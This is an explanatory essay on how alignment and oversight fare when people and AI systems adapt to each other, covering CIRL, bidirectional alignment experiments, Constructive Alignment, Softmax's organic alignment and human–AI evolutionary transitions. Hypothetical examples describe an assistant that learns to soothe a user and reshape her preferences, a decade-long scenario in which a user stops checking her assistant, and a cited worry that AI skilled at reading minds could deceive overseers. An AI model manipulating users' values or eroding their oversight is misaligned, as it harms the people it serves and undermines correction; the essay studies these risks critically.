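# Value drift and oversight when humans and AI systems adapt to each other

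## Separate agents or a joint system

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want, or ought to want. Most of this work involves two parties: a person, company or whole public with preferences, and a machine that must learn those preferences and act on them. For example, companies that train chatbots commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose.

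Some researchers and company founders think that people should change along with AI systems. They propose that the two adapt to each other, work so closely that they form a single thinking system, or even merge.

The separate-agent and joint-system views both go back to 1960. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that year that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership he had in mind to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig, and neither species can survive without the other. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such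 as by plotting graphs. He thought a computer could do that work while people set the goals and judged the results. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected symbiosis to be useful in the interim, which might last fifteen years, or ten, or 500.

Licklider thought superhuman machines would end the partnership, but fifty years later the philosopher David Chalmers saw them as a reason for people to integrate with machines. In 2010 Chalmers asked what place people could have in a world with AI systems far more intelligent than they are, and listed four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or by running a copy of the brain's workings on a computer. He thought that keeping up in the long run would probably mean giving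 up the biological brain.

### The separate-agent picture

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest statement of the ordinary view, in which the human and the AI are separate agents. It describes a game between a human and a robot, where a parameter, θ, represents what the human wants. The human knows θ before the first move, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. On each turn, both players see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and then providing it.

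In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human's preference for paperclips over staples is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A human with θ = 0.51, who likes paperclips very slightly more, would make two paperclips if working alone. A robot that assumed the human was working alone would infer only that θ was above 0.5, and would make ninety paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot understands this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes fifty of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot this way loses the human 0.02 of reward on the first two items and gains about 4 on the robot's.

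The game therefore leaves plenty of room for teaching and learning. But all the teaching is about a θ that never moves: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a "static" parameter, which the players' actions can reveal and cannot alter. Put in words, the separate-agent picture makes four assumptions:

1. There are two agents, the human and the AI system.
2. The human's values exist before the interaction begins.
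3. Those values stay fixed enough to serve as the standard.
4. The human can judge the system from outside.

People judge the AI system more in everyday practice than in the game. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional procedure, in which people first specify or demonstrate their goals, then evaluate whether the system meets them and correct it where it fails. To keep the problem tractable, researchers have assumed that the human's reward function (a mathematical description of what the person wants) is "stable, predefined and exogenous", where "exogenous" means that it comes from outside the interaction.

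McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers normally align two agents, at least one of which usually follows a static policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions). Their search stopped at November 2023, so it misses most of the recent work that criticizes this view. Many of the researchers they reviewed discussed changing values, but McKinlay and colleagues found that they had neglected the problem of keeping a system aligned as values change.

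Even so, a good reason to keep the assumptions is that a fixed θ gives engineers a standard for identifying mistakes. If a robot brings tea to someone who wanted coffee, it has clearly made a mistake. But if the robot may also change what the person wants, giving them a taste for tea can look like as good a service as fetching coffee.

This seems decisive for a task that takes one morning, but the assumptions about values look weaker over a longer period. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, which suggests that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was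 weak or uncertain.

Most of this evidence concerns fairly shallow preferences, though. Kanwal and Tran themselves separate four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence) and describe the abstract values as relatively persistent. An experiment that changes someone's choice of treatment does not show that the person has stopped caring about staying alive.

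### Three grades of integration

The alternatives differ in how closely they join the person to the AI system, but people often debate them as a single proposal.

Co-adaptation is a process in which people and AI systems each change in response to the other. It still involves two agents, but the human's values are no longer assumed to exist beforehand and stay fixed. Online recommendation is an everyday example. A listener clicks on a song, the recommender updates its predictions, the next songs change what the listener enjoys, and the listener clicks again. Kanwal and Tran remark that one weekend of this on YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

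Researchers who favour co-adaptation usually want people to do more than give simple feedback. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper from the field of human-computer interaction, objects that training methods often reduce people to labels, rankings, demonstrations or evaluations, and instead treats them as "co-adapting participants". McKinlay and colleagues, who also conclude that alignment is "two-way", want checks on the values of both the human and the system. However, the judgement of the person carrying out those checks also changes during co-adaptation. Co-adaptation therefore keeps an outside judge in principle, but it is an open question whether it can do so in practice.

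A joint system is a person or group and an AI system so closely coupled that they think or act together. The idea draws on Clark and Chalmers (1998), who asked in *The Extended Mind* where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and did not assume that the boundary is skin and skull. On their account, summarised in Closer to Truth's *A. Clark's Extended Mind*, a person and an outside object that influence each other can form a "coupled system" that is a cognitive system in its own right. Every part plays an active causal role, and removing the outside part lowers the person's competence, much as removing part of the brain would. Loss of competence proves little by itself, since a taxi driver without a car is also less competent, so the argument has to rest mainly on the two-way influence.

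Someone writing a difficult letter with a chatbot might type half a sentence, accept the ending it offers, and change the meaning of that phrase slightly, which gives her an idea for the next paragraph. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) place such work between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and extended processes, which draw on resources outside the body. Licklider had predicted that the contributions of people and machines would often be hard to separate.

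According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of the extended mind hold that parts of the environment can literally be parts of a person's mind, while supporters of embedded cognition deny this. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes a third approach, distributed cognition, as the study of how people and artefacts coordinate mental work, with no single person as the unit. Which theory is right matters little for alignment, because on any of them, someone who can no longer do a piece of thinking without an AI system, and cannot tell which parts of the result came from it, will have trouble judging that result.

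A joint system threatens the assumption of an outside judge because part of the judging now happens inside the system being judged. It also makes it less clear that the human and the AI are two separate agents. It does not necessarily change the human's aims. In Licklider's version, people continue to set the goals, though he added "at least in the early years". *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) presents the arrangement as natural, on the ground that building hybrid thinking systems is "our basic nature". This is probably true of notebooks and calculators, but an AI system, unlike a notebook, has a training objective, and its developer can revise it overnight.

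A merged agent is a joint system with one set of aims, whose parts no longer act as separate agents. Nobody has merged with an AI system in this sense, but the two halves of a healthy brain are a familiar example. They do somewhat different work, yet they don't bargain with each other as separate agents might. Sharing a reward is not enough for a merger. The human and the robot in the paperclip game receive the same reward, but it is the human's reward, and the robot has to guess at it. A merged agent would contain no separate human for the machine to serve, so the assumption of two agents would fail. The human's values, fixed or not, could no longer serve as an independent standard for judging the system, because they would be part of the merged agent. The stronger forms of Chalmers's integration are mergers of this kind.

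These grades don't have to occur in order. A listener and a recommender can change each other for years without ever forming a joint system. A person and a chatbot can form one while writing together for an hour, and neither may end up changing much.

### Ten years with one assistant

The difficulty is harder to see in short cases, because so little changes in an afternoon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a slightly longer example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Which request should it follow? In a darker version, the assistant's training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her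 to eat well. She ends up eating badly and approving of the outcome, though she would have hated it earlier.

Suppose the story lasts ten years. Ruth is thirty-four and teaches history at a secondary school when she starts to use a personalised assistant. In the first week she tells it that she means to stay in teaching and finish a book about her town, and asks it to help her find time for her brother, who is difficult. She checks everything it writes. The assistant stores what she tells it and adjusts to the answers she likes. It slowly takes on her letters, shopping and calendar, and eventually a good part of her money. The company that runs it replaces the underlying model several times but keeps its memory and manner, so to Ruth it is the same assistant.

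Ten years later, Ruth works for a firm that sells educational software, and earns more. The book is in a drawer. She gave up meat in the fourth year, after a long argument with the assistant that she still thinks she lost fairly. She and her brother get on better, mostly through messages that the assistant drafts. She rarely checks its work now. When she does, she compares it with an idea of a good letter that she got largely from the assistant's letters. She is content, and gives the assistant the highest rating whenever the company asks.

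Kirk and colleagues name three features of close relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, the relationship would lose its character with a different partner, and past dealings shape later ones. Ruth would recognise all three, and the researchers think her perception is what matters, whether or not the assistant feels anything. She and the assistant adapt to each other from the start, and by the middle of the decade they write letters as a joint system. They never merge, because the company has its own aims, such as getting her to renew, and can change the assistant without asking her. We don't know how typical Ruth would be. Kirk and colleagues note that much of what scientists know about people and computers comes from single-session experiments.

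The first of three objections a critic can raise to a life like this is that Ruth's values have drifted. Value drift is a lasting change in what someone values that they did not choose and that was not a response to good reasons. Giving up meat looks like a response to reasons, at least if the assistant argued honestly. The abandoned book is harder to classify, because people also abandon books when no AI is involved.

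Another objection is that Ruth has lost oversight, which is the ability to judge a system by a standard it does not control and to correct or stop it. She can still cancel her subscription, but she has no obvious reason to, since the letters are excellent by her present standard.

The last objection is to going further and merging Ruth with the assistant. The critic says this would leave the alignment problem unsolved, because someone would still have to ask whether the merged agent's aims are good and how many of them came from Ruth.

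## Adapting people and AI systems to each other

The mildest of these proposals is that the human and the AI system remain separate agents and both change. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) called this "bidirectional alignment" in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, and many researchers have since adopted the name. Shen and colleagues selected 411 of 34,213 publications from 2019 to early 2024 and found, much as McKinlay and colleagues did, that researchers often treated alignment as static.

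One direction, aligning AI to humans, is the familiar work of building people's values into a system. People may express those values through ratings, written principles, conversation or even the options they discard. The other direction, aligning humans to AI, covers how people adapt. Shen and colleagues include courses that teach how AI works, explanations of a model's answers, audits of deployed systems, working out when to trust a recommendation, and learning to code or speak in public from an AI tutor. They also include regulation and shifts in public acceptance of AI.

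The phrase "aligning humans to AI" hides an important distinction between learning how a system fails and changing one's standards to suit it. Suppose a student finds out that her chatbot invents references. She might start checking every reference it gives her, in which case she has adapted to the system but still wants what she wanted before. Or she might decide that accurate references matter less than she used to think. Critics of co-adaptation worry about this change of standard, but hardly anyone objects to the checking.

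Shen and colleagues mostly have the harmless sense in mind. Their category "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI" covers only correcting one's picture of how a system works and adjusting one's trust to its track record. Their definition of the human side is less clear. It includes understanding, critiquing, collaborating with and "adapting to" AI advances, and "adapting to" also describes the student who stops caring about references. They also expect AI use to change what people value, and ask researchers to keep watching for this. In a later version, *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) make the case to machine-learning researchers.

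Papers that took up the idea usually chose the harmless interpretation too. *Rationalize* (2026), on data analysis, describes the human side as helping people understand AI and work with it, but adds that people may feel less in control as the AI takes over more of the reasoning. *SPEAR* uses "recalibration" for changes in people's trust, expectations and behaviour. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), written by the organisers of a workshop, calls for co-adaptation "grounded in human and societal values". This makes sense if those values stay fixed while everything else adapts, but the paper also proposes studying how the goals of alignment have themselves evolved.

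In practice the two senses can be hard to tell apart. *DoubleAgents* (2025) cites work on the EvalGen tool, whose users changed their criteria for judging a model's outputs as they read more of them. Some of this is probably ordinary learning. A teacher often revises a marking scheme after the first ten essays, because nobody can list every fault in advance. But a model's habits could also become the user's standard in this way, and the user might not notice the difference.

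### A shared code for crossing a grid

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) presented Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), a computational method for training mutual adaptation. They tested it mainly on a navigation game called MapTalk.

In a two-player game, an AI moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles but sees only the 3 × 3 patch nearest to it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends hints. The pair gain 50 points for reaching the goal and lose 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each word they exchange. They have at most 80 steps.

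The partner with the map is also a program, a neural network "surrogate" that Li and Song used to stand in for a person. No people took part. They gave the surrogate some human failings. It garbles about one word in twenty, and it revises its way of communicating only one in ten times that it receives a message or guidance.

The players start with a small vocabulary. The surrogate has compass directions, the numbers one to four, landmarks and a few commands, while the AI has requests and proposals. A protocol generator takes in the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty, its recent errors and whether the score is rising or falling. It picks a code, which determines what the AI is likely to send. The codes have no preset meanings. Training strengthens the codes that lead to good scores, and a penalty keeps the messages simple. Another network translates the surrogate's internal representation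 of the situation into the AI's, and training makes the two more similar. An "instructor" network sometimes gives the surrogate guidance, with a small penalty each time.

Both players change during training, and Li and Song limit how far each may go. Each player begins with a policy, π₀, which gives the probability of everything it might do or say in a situation. After some training it has a new policy, π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

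D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)]

The sum runs over the possible actions, *a*, and comes to zero if nothing has changed. Each player has its own allowance, τ, and training adds this penalty:

λ × max(0, D(π‖π₀) − τ)

Change within the allowance therefore carries no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows with the size of the excess. The penalty's weight, λ, also rises after each round in which a player exceeds the allowance and falls after each round in which it doesn't. Suppose a surrogate starts out equally likely to send "north" or "east", and ends up sending "north" nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 using natural logarithms, so with an allowance of 0.4 this change would carry no penalty.

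Li and Song report that BiCA pairs reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of episodes, against 70.3 per cent for pairs in which only the AI adapted. They also report that synergy was 46 per cent higher, robustness under conditions unlike those in training was 23 per cent higher, and learned codes performed 84 per cent better than handcrafted ones.

These figures are weaker than they look. The 46 per cent is the rise in a composite score, from 56.3 to 82.2, which combines how well the players do together with how different they are from each other. The 23 and 84 per cent appear in the abstract and conclusion, but no table supports them. Li and Song also removed the protocol generator, the translator and the instructor from the one-way pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap in success came from letting the surrogate adapt. They also report a 230 per cent gain in "mutual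 adaptation", but the design nearly guaranteed a gain because they held one side of the other pairs fixed.

In follow-up tests, Li and Song tried fifteen variants of BiCA, with changes such as a larger set of codes or a tighter budget. These reached the goal in only 3 to 16 per cent of episodes, and Li and Song do not explain why the main result was so much higher. Loose budgets did better than tight ones, at 15.6 against 6.3 per cent. This would be worrying if it held up, because it would give developers a reason to let people change more. However, every success rate in the table of these results is a multiple of 1/32, so each variant may have been run for only 32 episodes, and the difference may be between five successes and two.

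Even at face value, the experiment has little to do with values. Both players pursue the same fixed reward throughout. The surrogate learns new habits and a new code for reaching the goal, much as a driver and a navigator might settle on hand signals. BiCA is an example of aligning humans to AI in the harmless sense, with a simulated human.

### Trials with people

A code that two programs invent together may be useless to anyone else. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. Programs that had learned together succeeded every time with their own partners and 18.75 per cent of the time with partners they hadn't learned with. These unfamiliar pairs often failed even when both programs had settled on the same recipe, apparently because each was waiting for signals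 the other hadn't learned. A real person wouldn't know BiCA's code either, but the games differ too much to predict how badly the person and the program would do together.

Biswas and colleagues solved the problem by training in layers. They wrote simple partners that each stick to a recipe, trained a second set of partners to adapt to those, and froze the second set. Then they trained their agent with the frozen partners. These partners respond to what the agent does, but they have stopped learning, so the agent can't build up a private code with them.

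They then recruited 25 people, each of whom played ten short games with this agent and ten with the strongest rival. The pairs delivered their dish in 79.6 per cent of games with the new agent and 52.0 per cent with the rival. They also improved from game to game with the new agent but not with the rival. This is better evidence for mutual adaptation than anything in BiCA, since the partners were people and the agent had never played with them before.

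With simulated partners, the agent succeeded by learning to lead. It committed to a recipe first in about four games out of five, and when it did, its partner followed 84 per cent of the time. Biswas and colleagues write that an agent with a model of how people adapt can "steer the interaction toward a stable, shared equilibrium". Who leads hardly matters in a kitchen where any of three salads counts as success, but it would matter if Ruth and her assistant were settling how she should deal with her brother.

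In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation to a model's reasoning and presented their work as bidirectional alignment. Their 43 participants, aged 19 to 30 and recruited through a university, worked with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Chen and colleagues gave each person guideline rules drawn from different data than the model's, so that person and model would disagree. One group could only read the model's rules, another could rewrite them, and a third could rewrite them and ask the AI to improve the new version.

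| | Read only | Rewrite | Rewrite with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people predicted the model's answer (income task, rules hidden) | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its own | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like the guidelines' | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who could rewrite the model's rules understood the model much better, but their changes made it about 19 points worse at its original job. Working with the AI recovered about half of that loss, so adaptation on both sides gave a better compromise than replacing the model's rules with the person's.

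In the interviews, one participant, a pharmacy student, had wondered why the AI gave age so little weight, and concluded, "now I see age isn't a strong factor". Another kept adding age to the house-price rules, saw the AI keep removing it, and said, "maybe I should just follow the AI". The student seems to have learned something and the other participant seems to have given up, but both moved towards the model, and the student might have said the same thing if the model had been wrong about age. Chen and colleagues also point out the opposite danger, that a model that follows a mistaken user will reinforce the mistake.

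Both trials were short, with Chen's sessions lasting about an hour. The researchers chose the goal in both, so nobody's own aims were at stake. This is typical of the field. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that neither side adapted in 23, only the AI adapted in eight, only the people in twelve, and both in seven. Almost none of the 50 measured whether the partnership improved over time. The review also notes a risk that repeated AI advice will erode the special knowledge that made the person useful to the team. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) proposes judging alignment over the whole course of a collaboration, which would help, but long studies still need to be run.

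### Changing values as well as habits

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go much further than changes of habit. They propose that people and advanced AI systems design a set of values together, and they write that human values "need to be adaptable to change". They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. They expect human feedback to be too poor a guide for such a system, and they see no good reason for it to keep conventional human values when it could work out others.

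This approach comes with two safeguards. The first is external oversight, in which automated tools find where an AI's values differ from people's and explain the differences to overseers, while people make the final decision. The second is to build concern for people into the AI itself. Zeng and colleagues would give it a sense of self, then the ability to infer what others think and feel, and then empathy, so that it treats people's interests as its own. They want this done early, while people can still control AI systems. They think each safeguard needs the other, because an AI that is good at inferring what people think may use that skill to deceive its overseers, and an AI that follows rules without understanding them may fail in unexpected ways.

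The shared values would include duties on both sides. People would respect an AI's privacy, for example, and the AI would be altruistic and keep people safe. Zeng and colleagues call this a very initial design and admit that nothing guarantees harmony between people and a superintelligence, but they believe such a system would have good reasons to live peacefully with the people it had developed its values with.

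The plan calls for people to keep the ultimate decision while their values evolve alongside the system they are judging. If the system has helped shape those values, the decision is less independent than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues also want the AI to learn morality from human societies while discarding human "biases and selfishness", but they do not explain who would decide which human values are biases.

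Kanwal and Tran make a more cautious proposal. They don't ask people to move towards AI. They think that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever anyone does, and that the sensible course is to govern the change. They call this "Constructive Alignment" and describe it as a control problem. A thermostat tracks the temperature of a room and acts to keep it within limits. In a similar way, an AI system would estimate how a person's preferences and beliefs are developing and choose its actions so that the development stays within limits. It would try to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five rules:

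- It should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make them more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The rule about the size of the change resembles the KL budget in BiCA, but it applies to what a person wants, whereas BiCA's applies to what a player does. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences at each moment, θₜ, with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. If *d* is a measure of distance, the rule is:

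Σₜ *d*(expected θₜ with the AI, expected θₜ under the baseline) ≤ *B*

*B* is the total budget, and a separate cap limits the gap at any one moment. Because the sum counts the gap at every step, a lasting shift uses more of the budget than a passing one. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be the effect a human tutor would have had.

### How much change, and in which direction

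These proposals differ a good deal, but a common argument runs through them:

1. People's preferences change over a long relationship with an AI system.
2. The system is one of the causes, whatever its designers intend.
3. A standard fixed at the start will therefore go out of date, and a standard based on people's latest approval will give the system credit for approval that it produced itself.
4. A person and an AI system can do better if both adapt than if only the AI does.
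5. Designers should therefore plan for change on both sides and govern it.

Kanwal and Tran rely on the first three premises, and Li and Song mainly on the fourth. Zeng and colleagues add that a superintelligence will outgrow present human values anyway. The first two premises are well supported for everyday preferences, but less so for deep values. The trials with people support the fourth for skills and expectations. The conclusion then follows if it means that designers should foresee and limit their influence, but not if it means that people ought to adopt values that suit AI systems better. A hospital inevitably affects what its patients expect from life, but this gives it no reason to lower their expectations to fit its budget.

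An obvious objection to the word "govern" is that a budget limits the amount of change but not its direction or who chooses it. The surrogate that came to send "north" nine times in ten had moved by 0.37. It would also have moved by 0.37 if it had come to send "east" nine times in ten, and the budget would have treated the two changes alike. In a game this is harmless, because the score soon shows which hint was right. But suppose Ruth gave up meat and also gave up her book, and the two were equally large changes in what she wants. A budget would allow both or forbid both, even though she thinks she was argued into giving up meat and can't say how she came to give up the book.

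Kanwal and Tran have a good reply, which is that the budget is only one of five rules. The rule about facts would stop the assistant from talking Ruth out of the book with false claims about how few people read local history. The rule about endorsement depends on whether she approves of what happened, so it takes the direction of the change into account. She judges by her preferences at the end of the period, which the assistant may have shaped, but the budget limits how far they can have moved. If Ruth has changed only a little from the person she would otherwise have become, her approval still carries some weight, so the two rules work better together than either does alone.

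This works only if the budget is small, but a small budget also blocks good changes. Kanwal and Tran accept that how people would have been without intervention is a poor baseline for those already heading towards addiction or violence, since a helpful system might have to change them a great deal. The budget can also fail to prevent drift. An assistant can mention the book less each month without saying anything false. And if the company started a new budget each time it replaced the underlying model, Ruth could change by the full amount several times in ten years.

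Someone also has to choose the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran say these choices involve moral commitments, and alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Li and Song likewise leave open how much influence an AI should have over the way people think. None of these proposals settles what gives a change of values authority.

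Letting users set the limit themselves partly answers the question of "who chose it". The software in Chen's study had a similar control for how closely the AI's revisions had to follow the user's own rules. One participant set it high to protect a factor that mattered to them, while another set it to the minimum, saying "I don't need the AI to stick to my structure".

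## Alignment as membership of a larger whole

Emmett Shear wants people and AI systems to become members of one group and share its goals, rather than remain two separate sides, as they do with a slider or a budget. Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, calls this organic alignment and co-founded a company, Softmax, to study it.

Softmax's mission statement of April 2025, *Align to flourish*, says that organic alignment occurs when individuals depend on each other and take on a common goal, the healthy development and flourishing of the whole group. Softmax's main model is the body. Muscle cells and liver cells do very different things, but on Softmax's account they share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing, and together they make a new individual whose goals are not simply the cells' goals added up. Softmax sees the same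 process in animal packs, families, companies and nations.

### The case against control

Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, its name for what most AI labs do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To control an AI system, someone has to give it rules to follow or a person to obey.
2. This works until the rules or the person are wrong.
3. The smarter the AI system is, the more likely that becomes.
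4. Control therefore "works best when the AI is weak and you need it least".
5. Organic alignment is a constant process of learning, so a smarter agent gets better at it.

The third step is right about means. A grandmaster who follows a beginner's advice on which chess moves to play loses far more than another beginner would, even though the advice is no worse. The step is less clearly right about aims. An assistant much cleverer than Ruth would know better than she does how to write to her brother, but that wouldn't make her wrong to want him in her life.

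A bigger problem with the last step is that being able to align with a group is different from wanting to. A good con artist understands a family very well but doesn't want to align with it. Zeng and colleagues made a similar point about AI systems that are skilled at inferring what people think. Under Softmax's definition, an agent does have a reason to want to cooperate, because the members need each other. But a much stronger AI system would presumably need people less, so organic alignment would also work best when the AI is weak.

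Shear could reply that a real member cares about the others and doesn't keep checking whether it still needs them. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, a summary of a podcast interview, he wants AI systems that genuinely care about people and can refuse harmful requests. This would solve the problem if it worked. However, someone would have to work out how to make an AI system care and then check that it really does, which is much of what alignment researchers are already trying to do.

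### From simulated colonies to game leagues

Softmax planned to start by putting many programs into simple game-like worlds, where they would learn by trial and error and each would have to find its role while the others were still finding theirs. Once small groups had learned to align, each group would act as a larger and more capable agent. These larger agents would then learn to align with each other, and so on, until they reached a scale at which they could enter into organic alignment with people. People would therefore join last, after the agents had become powerful, which is a late point to discover a mistake in the theory.

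Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a way of measuring progress. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs gather resources on an asteroid and defend their colony against a rogue swarm of machines. They can communicate only by moving and displaying emojis, and they score as a team. To measure how much each agent contributes, Softmax shuffles agents into random teams and compares the teams' scores. If teams with a certain agent average 60 points and teams without it average 50, then over enough games the agent probably accounts for the difference, because its teammates were chosen at random. The shuffling also penalises private codes like those that made the Overcooked programs play so badly with unfamiliar partners.

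This is a sensible test of whether an agent is a good teammate. But it doesn't test whether agents come to share a goal, as organic alignment is supposed to involve, because the designers supply the goal. Softmax acknowledges this gap and plans later games in which agents develop shared goals and values and play with people.

Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, explains what the company hopes to teach, using a poll that had spread on Twitter. Everybody presses a red button or a blue one. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, and if not, only the people who pressed red live. Red looks like the rational choice because it guarantees survival. However, if *b* is the share of people who press blue, the share who die is:

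*b* if *b* ≤ ½, and 0 if *b* > ½

In a group of 100 people, everyone survives if all vote red or at least 51 vote blue. If exactly 50 vote blue, those 50 die. The best choice therefore depends on what the others are likely to do.

Agarwal reports that AI models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and towards red when they reasoned at length, though small changes in wording could change their answers. Agarwal suspects that training on mathematics and coding teaches models to treat others' behaviour as fixed and optimise around it. Softmax wants to train models in settings where they are rewarded for reasoning well about others and keeping cooperation going.

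Agarwal also argues that alignment "won't mean loyalty to frozen 2026 preferences", and that an AI system must stay in contact with the process by which people argue, regret things and revise their values. Kanwal and Tran would agree that a fixed standard goes out of date. But Agarwal expects AI systems to take part in this process too, and staying in contact with it doesn't prevent them from steering it.

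Softmax has published little to test any of this. *Essays and research*, the company's list of its writing up to November 2026, contains essays but no experimental papers. Two essays from October, by Shear and his co-founder David Bloomin, are about where trust in AI comes from and the main approaches to alignment. By November the company's homepage, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, was offering leagues of multiplayer games in which people enter coding agents, improve them and climb the rankings. Softmax now calls itself an independent research lab, funded by a small group of individuals and organisations. Its claim that the cooperation and negotiation agents learn in these games "carry into the real world" is the one that most needs an experiment.

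### When two organisms become one

Two unrelated organisms have occasionally merged into a single new one, a process biologists call symbiogenesis. In the best-known case, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed an association that eventually produced the eukaryotic cell, the kind that animals and plants are made of. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Licklider's fig tree and insect have not merged in this way, since they still reproduce as separate species.

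Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether people and AI systems might go the same way, and called the question speculative. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, set out what it would take. Natural selection works on things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so a human and an AI system would count as one evolutionary individual if this were true of the two together:

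- **Variation:** human–AI composites differ from each other in ways that affect how well they do.
- **Reproduction:** composites give rise to new composites, and some produce more than others.
- **Inheritance:** new composites resemble the ones they came from.

By this test Ruth and her assistant are not one individual, however closely they work, because they don't reproduce as a pair. But suppose Ruth had a daughter, and the company built the daughter's assistant from a copy of Ruth's, including what it had learned from her. If every family did this, and families with one sort of assistant had more children than others, selection would begin to act on family and assistant together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) had already proposed inheritance of this kind. The AI can be inherited without becoming part of anyone's DNA, as long as there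 is a reliable rule for handing it down.

Rainey considers three routes by which people and AI systems might form a new individual. He thinks the clearest candidate is for parents to hand AI systems down to their children. In the second, AI systems copy themselves, evolve as separate lineages and then form partnerships with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. In the third, AI systems never reproduce but last a long time, improve through retraining, and change which people do well. Today's language models broadly fit the third description, but Rainey thinks it falls short of a new individual because people would go on reproducing and the composite would not.

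Selection among families would take many generations, but selection among companies might be faster. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. If a portable AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy it to a new town, where it would recruit staff and run a firm much like the original. Rainey expects that such firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Schönfeldt develops the idea of organisations that replicate in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

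None of these biologists proposes a way to make AI safe. In 2023 Rainey called certain transitions "imminently realizable", but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that his later paper only clarifies how we would recognise such a transition and doesn't predict one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to study past transitions so that they can steer this one towards close cooperation with AI that preserves human agency.

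A new evolutionary individual would not necessarily be a merged agent either. A eukaryotic cell, for example, passes all three of the biologists' tests but doesn't think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else a human–AI composite would need to have a mind of its own.

### Cells, cancers and mitochondria

Softmax's favourite example, the body, is an unusually easy case. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A liver cell leaves no lasting descendants, but this hardly matters in evolutionary terms because the body's eggs or sperm carry its genes. Biologists call a union of relatives like this "fraternal" and a union of unrelated partners "egalitarian". Rainey says an egalitarian union also needs a way to align the partners' reproductive interests and ensure that the partners are inherited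 together.

Unlike the cells of a body, people and AI systems don't share a common origin. Thousands of copies of the same AI model would be the closest equivalent to those cells. If a common origin is what makes bodies work, the copies should form a whole more easily with each other than with us. A reader who commented on *Alignment first intelligence later* had a similar worry, that organically aligned AI systems might start to see people as parasites on their greater whole.

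Softmax can fairly reply that unrelated people cooperate in companies and nations. But contracts, wages and police help them do so, and no member is vastly more capable than all the rest.

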